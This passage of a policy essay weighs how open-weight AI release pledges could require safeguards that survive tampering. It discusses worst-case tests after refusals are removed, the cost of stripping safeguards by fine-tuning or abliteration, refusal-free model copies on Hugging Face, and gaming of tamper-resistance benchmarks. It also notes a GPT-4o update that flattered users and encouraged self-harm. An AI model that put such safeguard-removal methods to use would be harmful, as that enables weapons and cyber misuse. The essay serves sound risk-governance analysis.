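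Amazon's rule is harder to apply to open weights. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon promises not to deploy a model without appropriate safeguards if the model reaches a critical capability threshold. It tests the limits of what a model can do in a "maximal capability evaluation" and evaluates the safeguards separately. Its listed safeguards include refusal-style alignment training and training that makes models resilient to malicious fine-tuning by customers. The framework's main text has no separate rule for models whose weights Amazon publishes.

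This doesn't matter for a model below the thresholds, because Amazon requires no special safeguards for it and could publish the weights. But Amazon's own reasoning weighs against openly releasing a model above them. The framework calls for security measures to keep outsiders away from the weights because someone with access could remove the guardrails, and publishing the weights gives everyone that access.

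The answer then depends on whether the maximal evaluation includes fine-tuning for harm, which the framework doesn't specify. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. Somebody assessing Ergo should look there for scores measured after the model's refusals were removed, since scores for the intact model would not be enough.

A finding that a hosted model is safe can't be assumed to hold if its weights are published. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that outside reviewers agreed that Amazon's hosted model was safe to release with its current protections, which it lists as refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring. If Amazon published the model's weights, only the refusals would go with them.

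The DeepSeek team made a similar distinction in its 2025 *Nature* article on R1. It acknowledged that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections, and reported better safety results when R1 ran behind an external risk-control system. People who download the weights can leave that system out. Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which makes the availability of other models central to the decision.

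An assessor can also judge Meta, Mistral and Nvidia against their Seoul promise to keep severe risks within thresholds. A safety report does not show that a developer has kept this promise if it credits refusal training with reducing a published model's risk without testing the model after that training is removed. Moonshot made no such promise in Seoul, but the same evidence is needed for its models.

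### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss reflects a common defence of open releases. If people can already download a model that is equally dangerous, another one adds little risk. Write c₀ for the dangerous ability of the best model already public. On this view the developer may publish if

c\* − c₀ < ε

where ε is an increase small enough to accept.

The argument is partly sound. A novice who can get the same help from Kimi K2 gains little from gpt-oss, and keeping gpt-oss private would not have made Kimi K2 unavailable. Wallace and colleagues emphasized such comparisons more than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights.

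It works only if the existing model is a substitute, which is difficult to establish. In the benchmarks that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads by 77.9 to 74.2 on one public programming test, while Ergo leads by 65.4 to 58.6 on Amazon's own software-engineering tasks. These tests measure ordinary programming, but tests of dangerous ability can also rank models differently, so whether a release advances the frontier may depend on which test the developer chooses.

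A model that is no more capable than its rivals could still be more useful to a criminal if it is faster, cheaper or easier to fine-tune. Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes for each of Amazon's tasks, against 21.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and cost about a tenth less. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison left out such factors. The comparison also left out harm done through other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

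A more basic objection is that c₀ rises with every release. If n developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, all of them can pass the test while the best public model climbs to nearly

c₀ + nε

The altered gpt-oss scored about 4 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on the SecureBio tests. If an increase of that size counts as small, ten such releases could add up to 40 points without any developer failing to meet the duty. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical levels with no single large step.

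A developer can reply that it is responsible only for the difference its own release makes. If it held back, a competitor would soon publish a similar model, so users would lose a good model and the public would gain little safety. That may be true of each developer alone, but the argument is circular as a defence of all of them, because each one's excuse is that the others have released models. It also assumes that the competitor would publish regardless, although companies watch what their rivals consider acceptable.

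The better reply is to add a fixed limit. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, and OpenAI first asked whether gpt-oss could reach High. This works only if the developer defines the limit carefully. OpenAI's definition of High refers to help that novices would not otherwise have, and Amazon's thresholds refer to help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", with internet search given as an example. If a developer also counted other companies' open-weight models as available tools, its absolute limit would rise with each release, and the chain could continue. A pledge can prevent this by fixing the baseline, for instance as what a novice could do with a search engine and no AI model.

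### Less room near the threshold

If the limit stays fixed, the worst-case test allows fewer releases as models improve. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss in 2025 partly because even its best closed models were then well below the High threshold in cybersecurity. By October 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with a closed model whose hacking ability had prompted international warnings that spring.

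OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology more than sixteen months ago. The leading open-weight models lag by about four months on average, so they have very probably surpassed its general level. How much they know about biological weapons also depends on their training data, but their developers can no longer assume that these models will pass, as they perhaps could in 2024.

Wallace and colleagues expected this. They wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Safe releases would then, they said, need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences. The test therefore only postpones the need for tamper resistance, though small and specialised models can keep passing it for some time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the related point that the ten most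 downloaded open-weight models differ so much in capability and risk that one label is a poor basis for judging them.

### Licences and hosting sites

Some developers use the licence to try to limit misuse after publication. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick, reports that under Ergo's licence, users may fine-tune, alter, redistribute and sell the model but may not deliberately bypass its safeguards. One day after the release, versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, and anyone who uses them breaches the licence.

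Ergo's hardware requirements did not prevent this. Even its smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of the newest data-centre chips to run. Few individuals own such machines, but one person or team with access to them was evidently enough.

Such a ban has some effect on companies, which have assets to lose and lawyers who read licences. It also gives Amazon a reason to ask a hosting site to take down an altered copy. But the prospect of breaching a contract will not deter someone planning a chemical attack. The licence is worth having, but it is not evidence that a dangerous model is safe to publish.

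Hosting sites can act against people whom the developer can't identify, but they have many models to deal with. The publication Transformer reported on 11 November 2026 that it had counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Uploaders choose these labels themselves, so the count misses altered models that lack such labels and may include some models that still refuse. It also doesn't show how many of the models are capable enough to be dangerous.

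Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 version said to refuse only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. A policy based on a model's purpose catches models whose uploaders state a harmful one, but the same weights may stay up if they are described more blandly.

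A ban on all refusal-free models would be simpler, but it would also block legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Transformer that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert, sees clear risks in giving such models away but agrees that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Their disagreement is hard to resolve without knowing who downloads the models, and anonymous downloads provide little information about that.

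Removal also affects only one site at a time. A malware case from November 2026 shows this, although the danger came from the files rather than the models' answers. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a security company found five collections of malicious model files on the site, at least four of them labelled as uncensored or abliterated. Hugging Face disabled all five, but this did not remove copies people had already downloaded, and on 29 November one of the files was still available on Ollama, another service, where it had 173 downloads.

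### Holding back the weights

A model that fails the worst-case test can still reach users if the developer hosts it, because filters, monitoring and bans then count as safeguards again. Many companies already publish a weaker model and host their strongest. OpenAI did this in 2025, when the gpt-oss models were open and o3 was not. The developer gives up the benefits of openness for its best model, and users who can't send their data to a supplier have to use the weaker one.

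The developer can also host a model first and publish the weights later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recommends research on such staged releases, because a trial period lets a developer see unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have reversed a release this way with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. However, a trial period won't reveal everything, since people who intend to remove the refusals may wait for the weights.

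Developers could also give the weights only to vetted users, such as hospitals, universities and security companies, under contract and with rules on storage. Those users would keep most of the benefits of openness, but the restriction would exclude everyone else, including many of the small organisations and researchers in poorer countries for whom open weights matter most.

Sharing weights with a vetted group is also only as secure as the group's most careless member. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Each recipient adds another chance of a leak, and a leak has the same result as an open release. A developer should therefore run the worst-case test before sharing the weights, even with a vetted group. If the model fails, the group has to be small, and its members need security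 close to the developer's own.

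## How much tamper resistance would satisfy a pledge

A developer would have less reason to hold back a model's weights if its safeguards could survive tampering. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* called such safeguards immature, but did not settle what a mature one would have to withstand. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A pledge that relies on tamper resistance has to define "sufficiently" with a figure that outsiders can check.

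### A clause that outsiders can check

Suppose a developer promises that nobody who spends less than B dollars within T years of release can turn its model into one that gives seriously dangerous help. In symbols:

d(a(θ)) ≤ D, for every attack a that costs less than B before time T

Here θ is the released weights, a(θ) is the altered model, d is its score on an agreed test of dangerous ability, and D is the highest acceptable score. The promise means little until the developer specifies the test, both limits, the period and who will check the result.

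A pledge should also name the specific dangers it covers, not just "misuse" in general, because a safeguard may last against one danger and fail against another. For example, a developer that filters its training data might be able to promise lasting protection against help with biological weapons, but only removable refusals for fraud.

Researchers usually state the attack budget in training steps, which is of little use to a policymaker. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that even a model that resists thousands of steps may fall to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. Money is a better unit because it can cover everything the attacker has to pay for. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets a precedent by estimating the dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for each model and type of harm. The estimate depends on the price of each attempt, how common working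 jailbreaks are, and how much testing it takes to confirm that one works reliably. It also depends on the attacker, so the leaderboard gives separate figures for those who screen candidates cheaply first and those who put every candidate through the full test.

For an open-weight model, a rough equivalent would be

cost of removal = r/p + data + labour

where r is the price of one fine-tuning run and p is its chance of success, so that the attacker needs 1/p runs on average. If a run costs 5,000 dollars and one in 20 succeeds, computing costs 100,000 dollars. With another 60,000 for data and 40,000 for skilled work, removal costs 200,000 dollars. These numbers are invented, and no outside test has shown that any safeguard on a leading model is this expensive to remove.

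The right size for B depends on who might attack. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain all the weights; and well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computers rival the model developer's. B should exceed what the most capable group likely to share its work could spend, because ordinary users can download whatever that group publishes. If professional teams share their work, a budget set at the level of a skilled developer is too low, even though skilled developers far outnumber the two groups above them. A government laboratory might well keep an altered model to itself, but altered copies of Amazon's Ergo appeared quickly, which suggests that some people with data-centre hardware share theirs.

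Specifying how much of a model's ability an attacker may keep is harder than it looks. In TamperBench, an attacked model may lose at most a tenth of its score on a general exam. When Hossain and colleagues raised this limit to a fifth, the attacks produced even higher harmfulness scores, especially on two small Qwen3 models.

The same limit could become a loophole if it were copied into a pledge. A model that has lost a fifth of its general ability may still be able to explain how to grow a virus, and its user may not care that it has become worse at unrelated subjects such as law. The clause needs no separate limit on general ability if d measures whether dangerous help is correct. If d measures only whether the model answers, a limit is necessary, but it should apply to ability in the dangerous subject.

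Auditors independent of the developer should check the pledge, and they should have the weights before release. Tse and colleagues say that such audits require full access to a model's weights and internal states, and that developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the data, training methods or tools. Outsiders also need permission to keep attacking the model after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models do not consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. A licence that bans users from bypassing safeguards needs a clear exception for people testing them, because otherwise the developer could sue anyone who shows that the safeguards fail.

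Cryptographic proofs of training may one day let auditors check, without seeing the data, whether a developer excluded certain material or applied a certain safety method. For now, producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights takes far too much computation.

### The cheapest of three routes

Someone who wants dangerous help can remove a model's safeguard, at a cost of R. But they can also use a comparable model that has no effective safeguard, at a cost of U, or teach the missing ability to a model that lacks it, at a cost of L. A sensible attacker takes the cheapest route, so the barrier is

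barrier = min(R, U, L)

The table applies this rule to a safeguard that costs 200,000 dollars to remove and compares the result with ordinary refusal training, assumed to cost 200 dollars to remove. All figures are illustrative and exclude the cost of running the model, which the attacker pays on every route.

| Situation | Remove the safeguard (R) | Use another model (U) | Teach the ability (L) | Barrier | Added by the stronger safeguard |
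|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model is public | 200,000 | – | 500,000 | 200,000 | 199,800 |
| A weaker public model is easy to teach | 200,000 | – | 50,000 | 50,000 | 49,800 |
| A rival publishes an equal model with ordinary refusals | 200,000 | 200 | 50,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Somebody publishes an equal model without refusals | 200,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the developer has kept its pledge but the public is no safer. Companies that sign nothing weaken other companies' pledges in this way. If Amazon had given Ergo a safeguard that cost 200,000 dollars to remove, an attacker could have turned to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on general ability and comes from a company that signed none of the main texts. Ergo's safeguard would have mattered only if Kimi's were also expensive to remove, or if Ergo were better at the attacker's particular task.

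A pledge should not let a signer drop its safeguard because a rival has published an unprotected model. The signer controls R and can fairly answer for it, while U depends on other people. If every company could lower its standard to match the weakest rival's, one careless release would excuse all the others from protecting their models. The rule is more useful for deciding which developers to press. A government that wants to make attacks harder may gain more by persuading one non-signer to protect its model than by asking existing signers to double the strength of their safeguards.

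A strong safeguard is also most useful on the most capable open-weight model, because attackers have no equally capable open-weight model to use instead. This lasts until someone releases an unprotected model of similar ability, which could take only months at the recent pace of releases. The safeguard would still do some good, because defenders can use those months.

### How long 200,000 dollars lasts

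Even if no rival publishes an equal model, the barrier will probably shrink. The published weights stay as they were, while attackers get better methods and cheaper machines. If the cost of removal falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

where C₀ is the cost at release. Nobody has measured r for attacks on safeguards. One possible stand-in comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who estimated how quickly developers are reducing the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Their central estimate is a sixfold fall each year. It rests on three families of Llama models, however, and the plausible range runs from no fall at all to a fiftyfold one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a slower rate of about threefold a year for algorithms. It also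 gives 1.3-fold a year for the computation a dollar buys, and the two together make 3.9-fold.

| Yearly fall in cost | At release | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 3.9-fold | $200,000 | $51,000 | $13,000 | $3,400 |
| Sixfold | $200,000 | $33,000 | $5,600 | $900 |
| Fiftyfold | $200,000 | $4,000 | $80 | $1.60 |

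At the sixfold rate, removal would cost 200 dollars in a little under four years. A developer that wanted it still to cost 200,000 dollars after three years would have to start much higher:

200,000 dollars × 6³ = 43.2 million dollars

These figures could easily be too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues studied the training of new models, and some of the savings they measured come from better designs, which an attacker can't fully apply to an existing model. More efficient training also doesn't make data or labour cheaper. In the worked example, computing accounts for half of the 200,000 dollars. If that half fell sixfold a year and the rest stayed the same, removal would cost about 117,000 dollars after one year and would never drop below 100,000.

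However, the other half of the cost could vanish quickly, because somebody might publish a suitable dataset and AI agents could take over much of the skilled work. A new kind of attack can also bring the whole cost down at once, as abliteration did for SEAM, a defence built to withstand fine-tuning. And once the first attacker publishes an altered copy, everyone else can use it for free. Actual costs are therefore more likely to fall in jumps than to follow the sixfold curve, which is best used to decide how much margin a developer needs.

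No developer could honestly promise that a model's safeguards will last forever, even though its weights cannot be recalled after release. A more reasonable pledge would require protection until the model no longer gives attackers much of an advantage, either because similar help is available elsewhere or because society has become better at resisting the attack. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their risk threshold, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year may become acceptable later. For a model that finds flaws in software, the period might be the time defenders need to find and repair the same flaws. For biological weapons, it would probably be years, since measures such as compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA take time to introduce. A pledge could set a different period for each danger and require enough resistance at release to allow for its expected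 decline over that period.

### Four possible wordings

The same company could be in breach of one pledge and in full compliance with another, depending on the wording.

| Duty | What an open releaser could do today | How an outsider would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Implement safeguards | Train the model to refuse some harmful requests | Show that the released model had no safeguard |
| Use the best available method | Filter the training data and add whatever tamper-resistance training the model can tolerate | Show that a better and affordable method existed and that the developer did not use it |
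| Withstand a stated budget | Promise to withstand a very small budget, or keep the weights private | Remove the safeguard repeatedly for less than the budget |
| Withstand a stated budget, or show acceptable risk with the safeguards removed | Publish models that pass a worst-case capability test and host the others | Produce a model above the danger limit for less than the budget, or show that the developer never ran the test |

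A pledge that only requires developers to implement safeguards is the easiest to keep and the least useful, because an outsider removing a model's refusals does not show that the developer broke it.

A duty to use the best available method would at least make developers do more as research improves. Pollution law has long used similar wording, and regulators decide which techniques count. Such a duty would also have changed what developers did, or at least what they reported. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues examined the published documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six models mentioned curating training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting them.

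But "best" is open to dispute. TAR made refusals somewhat more durable in outside tests but cut the model's exam score by more than half, so a developer could reasonably refuse to use it. The best available method may also be far too weak, in which case a company could apply it exactly and still publish a model that helps people build weapons after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

A duty to withstand attacks up to a stated budget is much easier to enforce, since one repeatable attack within the budget proves a breach, but the budget is hard to set. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a budget that developers could meet today would stop hardly anyone planning a serious attack. A budget of $200,000 would be meaningful, but it would rule out almost every open release, including small models with no dangerous knowledge, because their refusals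 can be removed too.

Giving developers a choice solves this problem. A developer can show that its safeguard withstands tampering within the budget, or it can remove the safeguard and show that the model's dangerous ability stays within the limit D. The formula d(a(θ)) ≤ D allows both, since a model with little dangerous ability satisfies it without any safeguard. Developers could then publish many useful models today, and tamper resistance would count toward the pledge once somebody could demonstrate it.

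Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a release on roughly this basis. The American company published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company says refusals can't serve as a durable safeguard for such a release. Before publishing, it therefore fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, and one, FAR.AI, concentrated on weapons and hacking. The altered versions were about as capable as existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

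This is good evidence, but it would only partly satisfy the choice. Thinking Machines mostly compared its models with models people could already download, so an assessor would still need to know whether the company's models were below a fixed limit. The company calls the comparison important but not sufficient, and says it does not yet have a complete release standard.

An outsider who suspects a breach of the pledge needs a way to prove it without publishing instructions for the attack. The pledge could name a body that receives the altered model or the method in confidence, repeats the attack and checks the costs. Developers could also pay a reward to anyone who defeats the safeguards for less than the stated budget. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong, because a criminal who had defeated them would not come forward.

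### The case against restrictions

Companies that depend on open weights have reason to fear that any demand for tamper resistance will turn into a ban. In July 2026 speculation was growing that the Trump administration might restrict open models, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, responded with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August Microsoft's published list of signatories had grown to more than 270. It included Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. It also included EleutherAI, whose researchers had helped show how well data filtering can work.

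The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of the weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

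Much of this is persuasive. A hospital that can run and repair its own defences is better off than one that depends on a single supplier, and a rule that blocked harmless models along with dangerous ones would do a lot of damage. But waiting for demonstrated harm makes little sense when a release is irreversible. If the first demonstration is an attack using the model, the developer can do nothing about the copies already downloaded. A worst-case test avoids this problem by demonstrating the danger in a laboratory before publication. If the signatories would accept that as a demonstration, they could accept the choice without giving up their main argument.

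The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may impose useless rules if they act before the evidence is strong, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the report, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, and tamper-resistant training is promising but has so far been hard to make robust. That is a reason to leave room in a pledge for better safeguards, but not to give developers credit for them in advance.

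### Withholding dangerous weights

Others think developers should keep dangerous weights private until they have shown that release is safe. Thinking Machines publishes weights itself but says that releasing them indiscriminately is not safe. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, but only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions. The developer stages or restricts the release of a yellow model, and suspends the release of a red one and assesses it again. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers instead of a choice between open and closed.

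The argument for withholding a model is strongest when it would be the first of its kind released to the public, because no rival offers the same help, no one can reverse the release, and the developer can't show that its safeguards will hold. But withholding also denies access to defenders and researchers, and its benefit shrinks once someone else publishes an equally capable model. A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

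A developer that stages a release must still decide whether to publish the weights. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to prepare, but once the weights were public, anyone could remove the refusals. If a model is above the danger limit and its safeguard can't withstand attacks within the budget, the choice requires the developer to withhold the weights. Below the limit, the developer is free to publish them. People who favour withholding would therefore get what they want for the most dangerous models, and the letter's signatories would get what they want for most of the rest, although the two groups would still disagree about where to set the limit.

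Casper, O'Brien and colleagues focus more on research that would make that line easier to draw than on drawing it themselves. They think that releasing some models' weights could enable serious misuse even with safeguards, and that keeping other models' weights private could hold back science or concentrate power. They ask researchers and policymakers to stay open to evidence for and against such risks. They set out 16 open problems, covering the choice of training data, tamper-resistant training and unlearning, tests of tampering, staged release, and ways to trace models after release. They suggest, for example, running tamper-resistance training for much longer or during pretraining, and simulating a wider variety of attacks. Researchers could also study models that are truly ignorant of a subject and try to reproduce that state in others.

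*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* shares several of these aims, including reliable unlearning and worst-case tests with deliberate retraining. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier. Companies currently have little incentive to try, because the work is risky and brings limited reward. A pledge that gave credit for proven safeguards would improve that incentive, since a developer with a strong enough safeguard could publish a model it would otherwise have to keep private.

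### The risk of certifying weak defences

A tamper-resistance clause could make matters worse if developers used it to advertise protection that hardly exists. Suppose the test requires safeguards to survive 500 steps of fine-tuning. A company passes, announces that its model is "certified tamper-resistant", and publishes weights it would otherwise have kept private. An attacker then trains the model for 2,000 steps and removes the refusals. Customers and ministers would have been better informed if the company had said that the refusals were removable.

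Developers could also build their safeguards around the test. TamperBench is public, so a company can tune its safeguards against the nine attacks until the model passes, yet leave it vulnerable to others. TAR improved against one attack after its designers added that attack to the training, which shows how misleading a known test can be. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues warn that a lack of common tests for tampering may also tempt developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

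A pledge that only requires safeguards, with no stated budget, already accepts weaker defences than a pledge with any budget would, without revealing how weak they are. If a pledge requires the developer to publish the lowest cost at which testers removed the safeguard, the attacks they tried and the date, buyers can see what the safeguard is worth. A report that testers removed it for 40 dollars in two hours would be bad publicity for the developer. A safeguard that fails below the budget B should earn no credit towards a release, even if it is much better than the last one.

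Testers also need attacks that the developer has not seen, and the freedom to invent new ones after studying the defence, because publishing the figure does not stop the developer from gaming the test. The certificate should also expire. With costs falling sixfold a year, a two-year-old result overstates the present barrier by a factor of 36, and a single published attack can invalidate last week's result. When a certificate lapses, the developer can't take back the weights, but it can stop citing the old figure, warn its users and apply the lower figure to its next release.

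The worry is still partly justified, because a low budget can become permanent once companies have built their release plans around it. Negotiators would be under pressure to choose a number that the signatories' models already meet. If they can't agree on one high enough to matter for weapons, they would do better to leave tamper resistance out and require every model to pass with its safeguards removed.
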